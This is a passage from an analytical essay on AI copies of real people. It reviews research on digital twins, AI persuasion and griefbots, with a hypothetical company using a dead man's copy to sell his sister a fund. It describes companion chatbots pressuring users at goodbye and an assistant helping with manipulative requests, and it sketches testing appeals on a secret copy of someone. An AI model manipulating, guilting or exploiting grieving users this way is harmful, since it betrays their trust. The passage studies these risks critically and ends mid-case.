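Peter's and Ruth's missing consents have different consequences. If Peter had agreed, in writing and with full understanding, to a griefbot for his sister, the company would not wrong him by copying him, but it would still be misusing his name to sell the fund and manipulating Ruth. If the company had instead told Ruth about the commission before she signed up, reminded her when the fund came up, and made it easy to refuse, her consent would be much stronger, but Peter's would still be missing. If the company never mentioned the fund at all, Ruth would have roughly what she agreed to, but the company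 would still have copied Peter without asking him and stored his friends' secrets.

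## From 2024: how closely a language model can copy one person

The company has eleven years of Peter's messages, whether or not he would have agreed to it. How closely it can copy him depends on how it uses them and what it needs the copy to do. Since 2024, researchers have tested copies of real people in two main ways. Some ask a copy survey questions and compare its answers with the person's own. Others have people who know the person chat with the copy and see whether they mistake it for the person.

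### Three ways to use someone's records

A developer can put the records into the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it writes anything. In *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a model the full transcript of a person's interview, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate that person. This method does not change the model. The model can draw on anything in the prompt, from the person's opinions to their choice of words, but a prompt has a maximum length, and a long one makes every reply slower and more expensive.

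Eleven years of messages may be too much for a prompt. The company could keep them in a searchable archive and fetch only the parts that seem relevant, a method called retrieval. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system like this to imitate the paper's lead author. They took 434,085 messages that he and his correspondents had written between 2013 and 2024, split the conversations into passages of 500 tokens, and indexed the passages by meaning. Each time someone wrote to the copy, the software found the 50 passages closest in meaning to the current conversation and added them to the prompt. The prompt also contained a personality profile, notes on the author's writing style and a short autobiography. If Ruth mentioned their mother's kitchen, retrieval could bring up what Peter had written about it, provided that such a passage exists and the search finds it.

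Fine-tuning, or further training, changes the model itself. The company would train the model on many of Peter's messages, adjusting its internal numbers until replies like his became more likely. This is useful for copying habits that are hard to describe in instructions, such as when he joked and when he just wrote "ok".

Two earlier tests, which Wellyanto and colleagues summarise, compared these methods. IMPersona built copies from people's own message histories and found that fine-tuning worked better than prompting. The Individual Turing Test used one volunteer's ten-year archive and found that fine-tuning was better at everyday chat style, while retrieval and similar memory systems were better at personal opinions and preferences. A company that wanted both could combine the methods. The best IMPersona copy was a fine-tuned model with an added memory.

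People can make these imitations outside a laboratory. Colleague Skill, a tool from 2026, uses a co-worker's messages to imitate them. Wellyanto and colleagues needed no fine-tuning or special hardware, and paid 3.9 cents per request to the language model. Message records are also becoming easier to collect, because large platforms let users download their own message history. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and search a user's Apple Messages.

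The author the system imitated did help, however, by answering a 120-question personality test and spending an hour writing the autobiography. Someone copying him without his knowledge would have had to guess all that from his messages. Peter can't help either, but Ruth could tell the company a great deal about him.

### Predicting a person's answers

Park and colleagues ran the best-known survey test. An AI interviewer talked for about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American life and attitudes), took a personality test, and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

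When participants retook the social survey two weeks later, they repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. This test-retest consistency is the usual ceiling for judging a digital twin, a language model that answers as a particular person. Researchers often divide the twin's score by this consistency rate, so a result of 100% means that the twin matches the person's original answers as well as the person does two weeks later.

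Newspapers and other papers often cite this work's 85% figure, which is easy to misread. It is a percentage of the ceiling, and it comes from the first version, of November 2024, for twins made from interviews alone. A later version left out 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview and reported 83% of the ceiling for twins made from interviews, 82% for those made from survey answers and 86% for those made from both. The interview twins in that version picked the right answer 65.7% of the time.

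The 2026 version uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead of the older GPT-4o and does better. Twins made from interviews gave the same answer as the person 69.4% of the time, twins made from surveys 69.3%, and twins made from both 72.8%. A smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on participants' responses reached 75.2%. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and others have similar interests, but the team designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded.

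In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 2,058 Americans, who answered more than 500 questions over several weeks. The researchers withheld the answers to some classic experiments on human judgement and a survey about prices, and asked the participants' digital twins to predict them. The twins scored 71.7%, which is 87.7% of the 81.7% that the same people scored when they answered again. The 87.7% figure makes the twins look more accurate than they were, because random guessing would have scored 59.2%. Guessing would have scored this high because the researchers gave partial credit for near misses on questions with a scale.

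Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then tested twins of the same kind in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as people's attitudes to hiring algorithms and whether they would share misinformation. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers was only 0.20, where 1 would mean that the twins captured the differences between people perfectly and 0 that they captured none of them. A twin's answer therefore typically accounts for about 4% of the variation between people (0.20 squared). The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person.

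These results seem to contradict each other, but Toubia and several of his co-authors worked on both papers.

### How a copy can score well and know nobody

Suppose that 80% of people say yes to every question in a survey, and that people repeat their own answers 90% of the time. A program that always says yes will be right 80% of the time. Divided by the ceiling, that is

0.80 / 0.90 ≈ 0.89,

so the program achieves 89% of the best possible score while knowing nothing about anybody. It gives everyone the same answer, so it cannot tell us who would say no.

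A second program might use some information about people and get exactly the same score. Suppose it predicts "no" for 20 people out of 100, and half of those do say no. It is right about 70 of the people who say yes and 10 of those who say no, or 80 in all. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.375 with the real answers, because it picks out the people who say no much better than chance. A reader who sees only the accuracy score can't tell this program from the one that always says yes.

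Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found the same thing in real data. They rescored Toubia and colleagues' twins against a rule that ignores the individual and predicts the average of everyone else's answers to the question. The rule reached 92.6% of the ceiling, and the twins 89.0%. The rule also beat the language model by one to two percentage points in the other three datasets they examined.

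This comparison puts the twins at some disadvantage, because the rule uses other people's answers to the same question, which the twins didn't have and a company usually won't have either. But a high score can't show that a twin captures what is distinctive about its person if a rule that ignores the person scores higher.

A twin's correlation might also be low because people answered more or less at random, which no model could predict. Ahn and colleagues checked this with the questions that people had answered twice. About 61% of the variation in how individuals differed from the average was stable, so a perfect twin could have accounted for that much, but the actual twins accounted for about 5%.

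The twins' predictions did contain some information about individual participants. When Ahn and colleagues randomly swapped the predictions between participants in the 19 later studies, the share of variation they explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that such a swap would not change the average for the whole group. A set of twins can therefore reproduce the result of an experiment while giving very little information about which participant did what.

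Most of what the twins missed was how a person differs from others on particular questions. A person may like jazz and dislike coriander more than most people do, and a general description of their character would reveal neither. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis, stable differences like these accounted for over eight times as much variation as a general tendency to answer high or low. The twins recovered about a tenth of them, compared with 58% for the person's own earlier answer to the same question.

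| Twins | Twin's score | Same people asked again | One answer for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, interview | 69.4% | 79.5% | 59.3% |
| Park and colleagues, interview and surveys | 72.8% | 79.5% | 59.3% |
| Park and colleagues, fine-tuned | 75.2% | 79.5% | 59.3% |
| Toubia and colleagues, as Ahn and colleagues rescored them | 72.7% | 81.6% | 75.6% |

The two studies scored answers differently, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. Even so, Park and colleagues' twins pass the test that Toubia and colleagues' twins fail. Giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 59.3%, and the twins made from interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency. They also agreed with their own person more often (73% of the time) than with a twin given no information about anyone (64%). Twins given only a person's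 age, sex, race and politics agreed more often with the no-information twin than with their own person.

The newer model may explain part of the improvement, but when Ahn and colleagues compared several models on the 19 later studies, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, none did better than the older GPT-4.1. The more important reason is probably that the records and questions covered the same topics. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly answered about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. For example, someone who says they are a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Predicting someone's answer to a probability puzzle from a personality test, as Toubia and colleagues' twins had to, is much harder. The twins did far better on questions about government policy than on most others, perhaps because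 the records included the person's politics.

This matters for Peter because messages to a sister are full of opinions on particular things. If he complained about a cousin's wedding in 2019, retrieval can find the complaint, and an earlier answer is the best guide to a later one. The company's copy could therefore be better than a survey twin on subjects that came up in his messages and much worse on other subjects. This is only a guess, because none of these survey tests used private messages.

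### What the twins still get wrong

Twins also err in ways that make people look more sensible and better informed than they are. Toubia and colleagues asked about an imaginary vaccine with a 5% risk of death, against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the participants refused it, but only 4% of the twins did. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, though an accurate copy of someone bad at geography would be bad at it too.

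Peng and colleagues call this hyper-rationality and list four other distortions: twins resemble one another too much, fall back on stereotypes, represent some groups less accurately than others, and have ideological biases. Park and colleagues found that giving the model interviews and surveys instead of demographic facts alone roughly halved most of the distortions they measured, but did not reduce hyper-rationality.

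That failure showed up in the games for money, in which participants decided, for instance, how much to share with another player or how far to trust one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices differed from the person's by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, however much the model knew about the person. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. So the twins were no better than the average choice at predicting what an individual would do with money, which is what an operator like the company would most want to know. However, the games involved strangers and small sums, and a decision about an inheritance may be easier or harder to predict.

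### Fooling someone's friends

A survey cannot show whether a copy would convince anyone in conversation. IMPersona tested this by having judges chat with a single partner and decide whether it was the human they knew or a program. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, the best copy passed as the human 44.4% of the time. In the Individual Turing Test, judges ranked replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. The copies failed when the judges knew the volunteer and did far better when the judges were strangers.

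Wellyanto and colleagues made the task more like Alan Turing's original test in their Personal Imitation Game, published in November 2026. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players, someone the judge knows and an impersonator of that person. All three discuss an invented emergency, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the topic, since asking about last year's birthday present, for example, would immediately reveal which player is real.

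The researchers first played it with ten groups of three people who knew each other well. The judges identified the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not clearly better than guessing, although they were about 80% confident on average. People are apparently not very good at recognising a friend over text when another friend is trying to imitate that person.

They then recruited 20 friends and colleagues of the lead author, who had known him for an average of about six and a half years, and did not tell them that an AI would take part. In 10 rounds, the system and a friend both impersonated the lead author, and the judges chose the system in 7. In 20 rounds, the system competed against the lead author himself, and the judges chose him in 13.

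The samples are too small to show that the program imitates the author better than his friends do, or that he plays himself better than the program does. If all the judges had been tossing coins, a result at least as lopsided as 7 out of 10 would still occur about 34% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 13 out of 20 about 26% of the time. The results also don't show that the copy is as good as the original. The author's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, a range that includes both 50%, where nobody could tell the two apart, and rates at which his friends would usually notice the difference, such as 82%.

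Some conditions helped the system. The judges could not ask about shared memories, and in the rounds against the system the author had to keep up two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself. But the judges also knew that one player was an impostor and were trying to catch them, and the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now obsolete. The results come from one man and his archive, so they could differ for someone with a less recognisable or more complicated style.

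When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 said they had suspected it. The main giveaway was too much imitation. The system used the author's favourite emojis too often and began several messages in the same way. One friend noticed that it used a catchphrase early in the conversation, although the author normally saved it for the end.

The model was also too agreeable. It didn't react when a friend called the players incompetent, though the friend was sure the author would have pushed back. The researchers admit this may be partly because they prompted the model to stay on topic.

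The system rarely invented facts, but it made poor use of the true ones. One judge recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where the two had been to a bachelor party. The system was given the same exchange but did not take up the subject. Another time, it mentioned an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no obvious reason. The judge looked up the temple and wondered whether the author had ever been to New York.

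Ruth is a harder judge than these friends because she has known Peter all her life and can ask the copy anything. But she is not trying to catch an impostor, and she has no real Peter in the same chat to compare it with. She might also forgive it for using his favourite joke too often, just as the mourners excused their griefbots' mistakes.

### Sounding like someone and predicting them

A copy may sound exactly like someone and still be wrong about what they would do, or predict their choices well without sounding like them. Park and colleagues showed the latter by having a model turn the interviews into bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the person's way of talking. The twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. A copy of Peter made from bullet points might predict how he would have voted, but Ruth wouldn't talk to it for long because it wouldn't sound like him.

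In the rounds against the author, seven of his friends mistook the system for him, and five of them said they had relied on writing style. Yet the system failed to do simple things he would have done, such as answering an insult.

Fine-tuning can make twins more humanlike as a group while making each one worse at predicting its own person's specific views. Ahn and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 twins on the participants' earlier survey answers. The twins' answers to a question varied only 63% as much as real people's answers before fine-tuning, and 93% as much afterwards, but each twin matched its own person less well. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model did improve at matching individuals, probably because its training covered the same kinds of questions as the test. So fine-tuning helps most with what the training data contains, and a company with only Peter's chats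 would mainly be training the model to chat like him.

The interviews with users suggested that mourners care more about whether a griefbot's reply feels like the person than whether it is accurate. Predicting what Peter would say matters mainly when Ruth asks for an opinion of his that she already knows. If he hated their uncle and the program defends the uncle, the copy will fail however well it has learned Peter's spelling. Retrieval can prevent some of these mistakes, and an apology or a vague answer may cover others.

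A copy of a living person, such as a son asking his mother for money, also has to sound right, but perhaps only for a few minutes. The mother may be worried rather than suspicious. Wellyanto and colleagues expect a copy to pass more easily in everyday conversation than in their game, because people normally assume that others are who they say they are. But the mother can ask a personal question, which the game did not allow.

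A secret copy of Ruth has to react as she would when the operator tries out different appeals for money, but it need not sound like her, because she will never meet it. Nothing in the survey tests suggests that it could predict her reactions reliably. The twins did badly with money, and in Park and colleagues' five experiments, whatever the researchers changed typically affected even the best-informed twins almost five times as much as it affected real people. An appeal that worked well on the copy might therefore have little effect on Ruth.

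Exaggeration matters less if the operator only wants to know which of several appeals works best, as long as the copy ranks them correctly. Across the five experiments, the effects that Park and colleagues' twins predicted had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones, although five is a small number. That ranking describes the average participant, and the twins mostly capture what people have in common. These limits matter little to an operator who writes to a hundred thousand bereaved people, but more to one who is interested in Ruth alone.

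An open copy of Ruth, which she knows is modeled on her, needs to share some of her opinions and turns of phrase. Ruth can judge the likeness well, since nobody knows her views better than she does. A composite needs neither kind of likeness, because Ruth has no original to compare it with. It only has to stay consistent and be good company.

When the program recommends the investment fund, it only needs to sound like Peter, because the company has already decided what it will say. Peter probably never wrote about that fund, so the model has no earlier opinion to retrieve, and nothing in the research suggests that it could work out what he would have thought.

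## From 2025: measured persuasion and emotional manipulation by AI

The company has decided that the program will recommend the fund, but it still has to choose the wording. It could test ten versions on a secret copy of Ruth and use the one that works best. Or it could use her bond with her brother and have the program ask in a way that makes it hard for her to say no to him. Researchers have measured parts of both methods since 2025, though almost always with a plain chatbot or an invented character.

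### Trying messages on a copy of the recipient

*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether digital twins based on large language models could predict how individual smokers would rate messages meant to help them quit. Each of 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 rated ten messages from a set of 124 on a five-point scale, for their content and for how much they would help with cravings and with quitting. Each twin received one smoker's profile, including smoking habits and motivation to quit, and that smoker's ratings of seven messages. It then predicted the smoker's ratings of the other three.

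The best twins gave exactly the right rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the question. Language models that were not given the person's earlier ratings reached 39% at most, and conventional statistical models 38%. Some of those language models were given the same profile as the twins, so the improvement probably came mostly from the seven earlier ratings. Past answers again seem to predict a person's responses best, and a program that talks to Ruth most evenings can easily collect her reactions to earlier requests.

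However, part of the improvement may come from learning how a person uses the scale. If someone rates nearly everything "very good", a twin can predict their ratings accurately without identifying which message they would like best. Han and colleagues also had the models pick the best 5 to 25 messages. Smokers rated these picks higher than random ones and less than half a point lower than picks based on people's real ratings. But nobody rated more than ten messages, so a top 25 can only show which messages people liked in general.

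The smokers were also trying to quit, or planned to within a month, and they only rated the messages. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may not fully reflect what people later do.

### What the best of ten is worth

Suppose the company writes ten versions of its request, and their effects on Ruth vary independently along a bell curve. On average, the best of the ten will lie about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The company doesn't know which one that is, so it picks the twin's favourite. If the twin's predictions have a correlation of r with Ruth's real responses, the expected gain over a version picked at random is

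gain = r × 1.54 standard deviations.

A twin with a correlation of 0.2 therefore gives a gain of about 0.31 standard deviations, compared with about 1.23 for a twin with a correlation of 0.8. Improving the twin helps more than writing more versions. The best of a hundred versions would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the twin with a correlation of 0.2 would still give a gain of only about 0.5.

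How much a twin helps the operator depends on how much the wording matters to Ruth. If her chance of paying has a standard deviation of two percentage points across versions, the weaker twin raises it by about 0.6 points and the better one by about 2.5. The weaker twin would hardly increase the risk to Ruth, but an operator that used equally weak twins for a hundred thousand recipients would get about 600 more payments.

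The company needs the correlation across different messages for one person, which the usual twin studies do not measure. The average correlation of 0.20 from the earlier twin studies was calculated across different people's answers to the same question. A twin might correctly predict that Ruth is more generous than most people but not which appeal would move her. A model with no information about her might also rank the ten appeals well because most people respond to them in much the same order, in which case the company wouldn't need a copy of Ruth.

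To measure the right correlation, researchers would have to show each person many messages and compare the twin's ranking with that person's real responses. Three held-out ratings per smoker are too few for this. This measurement is even harder with requests for money, because refusing one request changes how a person responds to the next.

### Practising on simulated listeners

A company could also train its program on whole conversations. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained a program to ask for donations to Save the Children. At each turn, it chooses one of 27 strategies, such as praising the listener or stressing the charity's credibility. It also updates its estimate of the listener's personality from the latest exchange. During training, the program received a reward when the listener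 agreed to donate, a larger reward for a larger donation, and a penalty if the listener had second thoughts. Zeng and colleagues report that the personality estimates increased the program's total reward and that the penalty made listeners go back on their promises less often.

But a language model played the listener, both in the 1,000 practice conversations and in the tests. In the published sample conversation, this listener is enthusiastic from its first reply. When the program asks how much it would give, the listener starts doing the persuader's job, asking whether two dollars would feel comfortable and explaining how many children that would feed. A program that trains against such a listener may mostly learn what works on an agreeable language model.

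The listener was not a copy of any particular person either. The study shows how an operator could set up the practice, including a penalty aimed at second thoughts, but not that the practice would work on Ruth.

### Whether it helps to know the recipient

A copy of Ruth is worth building only if messages tailored to her are more effective than messages that work on most people. Some studies suggest that they would be. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises four studies by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles did better than untailored ones. It also describes debates in which GPT-4, when given some demographic facts about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human about two-thirds of the time.

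Other studies found little or no gain from personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that in some large studies it added little to a strong general prompt. A 2025 study of political persuasion tried several ways of personalising arguments, including further training of the model. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), these methods had a small effect compared with using a larger model or a different rhetorical strategy. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation, so it had little evidence to combine.

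Meguellati and colleagues' own experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly than their subtitle, "From Personalization Parity to Persuasion Superiority", suggests. When a language model and human experts both wrote advertisements for a particular personality type, people of that type chose the model's version 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. When both used general principles, such as citing an authority or saying that many others had bought the product, people preferred the model's version 59.1% of the time. The experiments can't show that personalisation is useless, because they compare the model with human writers rather than personalised advertisements with general ones.

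*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals raised more than general ones in only one of the studies, but appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both. If the company's copy of Ruth is inaccurate, the company might therefore do better without it.

Overall, accurate personalisation seems to make persuasion slightly more effective. But most of these studies used demographic facts or personality scores, and nobody has tested what an operator could do with eleven years of someone's private messages. Knowing that Ruth is an anxious person is much less useful to an operator than knowing that she still feels guilty about her last quarrel with Peter.

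### Persuasion by a stranger

Language models can be very persuasive without a bond with the person or private information about them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a position on British policy for a median of 14 minutes, and the other person did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 5 for ordinary people and 8 for elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research.

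The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

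If Peter wrote short messages, a program that sends Ruth 300 words on the fund's past returns will not sound like him. The shortened AI seemed more human but lost the advantage it got from writing more. The company would have to choose between sounding like Peter and giving Ruth more arguments, or hope that her trust in Peter makes up for the missing ones. Even the shortened AI was as persuasive as trained debaters, though, so keeping messages short would limit the company only somewhat.

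The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking with an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. The AI clearly did better, but the "more than 3x" in the paper's abstract is rough, because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving part of a £1 bonus to a well-known charity is also very different from moving an inheritance.

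In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This fading doesn't protect Ruth, because the company doesn't need her to stay convinced. She can transfer the money in five minutes, and the program can raise the subject again the next evening. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen these effects, and the researchers list this as a question for future work.

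They also warn that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. The living Peter might have persuaded Ruth more easily than any chatbot could. If Ruth gave the program even some of the trust she had in him, it could have his influence as well as the model's skill. The experiment cannot show whether that happens.

### Pressure at the goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* is the best-known study of emotional pressure by chatbots. It first examined whether users say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in about 12% to 23% of conversations on three services, more often in longer ones. Operators can easily detect a goodbye and exploit it.

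They then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's character and said goodbye, 200 times on each app. The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon
- hinting at something the user would miss
- implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot
- pressing the user to answer a question
- ignoring the goodbye
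- describing the chatbot as physically holding the user back

The often-quoted figure of 37% is the average for five of the apps, which ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation and never used any of these tactics. Including it would lower the average to about 31%. The differences between apps matter more than the average because they show that companies can build a companion app without using these tactics to keep people from leaving.

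To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an invented character called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie either wished them a peaceful day or used one of five tactics (the researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye). All five kept people chatting longer. The most effective was saying that she had one more thing to tell them, which raised the average number of messages people sent after the goodbye from 0.23 to 3.60. The paper's claim that engagement rose by up to 14 times is based on this count. Time spent after the goodbye rose about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98.

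The tactics affect behaviour, but they took up at most about a minute and a half of the user's time. The comparison also exaggerates the role of emotion, because a promise of one more thing all but requires an answer, unlike a wish for a peaceful day. People who received that promise stayed out of curiosity, and some people who received more forceful messages kept writing because they were angry. Enjoyment did not explain why anyone stayed. Among a sample of those who wrote back, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite about it, as if they did not want to offend the program.

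Guilt had no measurable effect, which is not surprising after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. In a second experiment, the curiosity tactic worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. This shows that an operator doesn't need a bond to delay someone's exit, but the experiment didn't measure what a bond of several months would add. If Ruth says goodnight and the program replies in Peter's words that he hates it when she goes, guilt might work very well.

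The researchers also asked 1,137 people to imagine getting such replies. Clingy or controlling replies made them much more inclined to stop using the app and complain about it, but the hint of one more thing did not. This gives a company that wants to keep its customers a reason to prefer the tactic that people resent least. The same may apply to advertising. Meguellati and colleagues cite research by Tang and colleagues in which people often failed to notice personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's answers, and trusted the chatbot less once it disclosed them. If Ruth reacts the same way, the company does better by not disclosing its commission.

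### Attachment over a longer time

Users of companion chatbots report guilt after longer relationships. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting the account or leaving it idle. Some companions made this worse by describing themselves as hurt or afraid. One user wrote around 2022 that they knew their companion was a program but cared what happened to her, and worried about who would look after her if they could no longer talk to her. They had not spoken to her for a day because they didn't know how to face her.

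These are users' own accounts, though, and people who post about their companions online are likely to be more attached than most users. Knox and colleagues present the links between a companion's traits and specific harms as hypotheses for others to test. They also suggest a gentler way to end such relationships, modeled on Tamagotchi virtual pets. Some of these pets grow up, find a partner and leave their owner instead of dying. The makers of a griefbot could write a similar farewell.

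Because researchers cannot randomly assign attachment itself, they can instead randomly assign people to chatbots that encourage it to different degrees. *Tailored to you* describes a 2025 trial of this kind, in which Kirk and colleagues followed people over time. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship and studied the effects on users' wellbeing and on how engaging and likeable users found it. This is the right way to find out whether a chatbot's behaviour causes attachment or whether lonely people use chatbots more. A test of manipulation would also need the chatbot to ask its users for something.

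Some evidence suggests that warm feelings toward a chatbot may not be enough to change what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* describes recent experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality while it talked to people about giving to charity. These changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how much empathy they felt, but had no consistent effect on whether they gave. An operator could therefore make Ruth fonder of the program and still get no more of her money. However, the finding may not apply to people who would miss a chatbot if it were gone, which is a much stronger attachment than liking it during a conversation about charity.

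### Helping one person to manipulate another

The operator could also be a relative with no technical skill who asks an ordinary AI assistant for help. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, tested whether an assistant would give such help, using 110 requests they wrote. Half were written as if from someone who wanted to deceive, isolate or pressure another person, and half as if from someone who feared this was happening to them. A safe assistant should refuse the first kind and help with the second, but they are hard to tell apart because both mention the same things.

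The assistant ran on a small open model without special safeguards, and an automated judge found that it helped with 69% of the manipulative requests. A general safety instruction reduced this only to 60%. A filter designed for relationships reduced it to zero, but this was almost guaranteed because the filter used the same judge's scores to decide what to block. A second automated judge also found no harmful help after filtering, but it counted only 36% of the unfiltered answers as harmful, compared with the first judge's 69%. Human reviewers also disagreed fairly often, because advice on winning back someone's attention can be innocent or manipulative depending on who asks.

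Tan and colleagues measured what the assistant would write, and nobody received the messages. Their results show that a would-be manipulator can get help from at least one freely available model, but not that the help would work or that larger commercial assistants would give it as readily.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments used a copy of someone the recipient knew. Jessie and the Replika companions were invented characters, and the AI that argued about British policy had no identity. To find out whether resembling a loved one makes a copy more influential, researchers would need to compare a copy of the loved one with an equally good copy of someone else.

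Researchers could recruit pairs of friends and copy one friend in each pair, with that friend's consent. The other friend would talk for several weeks with either that copy or a copy of a stranger, and would know which it was. The comparison would help show whether people were responding to their friend or just to a warm and attentive program. The researchers would measure the bond before either copy made a request. Both copies would then ask for the same thing and give the same reasons, each in its own style. A third group could get the request as a plain message from the organisers, to show what the relationship adds.

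Participants should have to give up something to agree to the request, such as part of their payment for the study. The researchers would have to explain everything afterwards and return the money. They would also need many participants. If 20% of people agreed when a stranger's copy asked and 25% when their friend's copy asked, the study would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 20% and 30%, about 290 in each would be enough. Recruiting over two thousand pairs of willing friends for the larger study would be expensive, though the copies might be fairly cheap.

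Even then, the result might not apply to Ruth, because someone who can phone the real friend has less reason to cling to a copy. Testing bereaved people would be more informative, but it is hard to justify having a simulated dead brother ask for money, even if the researchers return it. The simulation could instead make a harmless request, such as asking the person to choose which of two equally good charities receives a donation from the researchers.

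## 2024 to 2026: reported cases and the laws that followed

Nobody has run that experiment, so the next best evidence comes from cases outside the laboratory. Since 2024, several people have come to harm, or say they have, after somebody used AI to imitate a real person's voice, face or name. Each case contains some of the steps that Ruth's case depends on, though none matches hers.

### A daughter's voice on the telephone

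Criminals have used cloned voices to ask frightened relatives for emergency money. Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, lost $15,000 this way in July 2025, according to her family. She heard what she thought was her daughter crying after a car accident. A stranger claiming to be her daughter's lawyer then asked for bail money, and Brightwell handed over the cash.

It is hard to be sure that a particular call used a clone, because victims rarely record these calls and a frightened mother could easily mistake a stranger's sobbing for her daughter's. But the family's explanation is believable, since people are bad at detecting voice clones.

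Brightwell loved her daughter and never formed a bond with the copy. The callers needed her to mistake it for her daughter for only an hour or so.

### A murdered girl on Character.AI

On 2 October 2024, Drew Crecente received a Google alert about his daughter Jennifer Ann, whose former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. Someone had made her into a chatbot on Character.AI, a website where users create characters for others to talk to. The profile used her full name and yearbook photograph but called her a video game journalist. The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024) suggests this mistake arose because her uncle Brian founded a video game news site and software may have written the biography.

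The operator was a user whose name Crecente did not recognise, and the recipients were strangers. Loh's *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* reports that a counter on the profile showed at least 69 chats. Neither article describes anyone who grew attached to the character or did anything because of it. The character had Jennifer's name and face but apparently nothing of her personality, so it was barely a copy of her.

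The chatbot badly distressed her father, although he never talked to it. He told the Post that he had looked for a big red button that would make it stop. Most of the steps involved in manipulation were missing, so manipulation did not cause this harm, but the case shows that a griefbot's maker can hurt a family just by putting the bot where they will find it.

Character.AI's terms already forbade impersonation. Crecente used the company's support form and got an automated reply. His brother complained to almost 31,000 followers on X, and 90 minutes later the company announced that it had removed the character. Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Loh that this was not quite impersonation because the page made clear that the character was an AI. That may be right for the strangers, but it does not address the father's complaint that nobody had asked him.

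### Christopher Pelkey's statement to the judge

In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road rage encounter in Chandler, Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister Stacey Wales played a video in which an AI simulation of Pelkey addressed the court.

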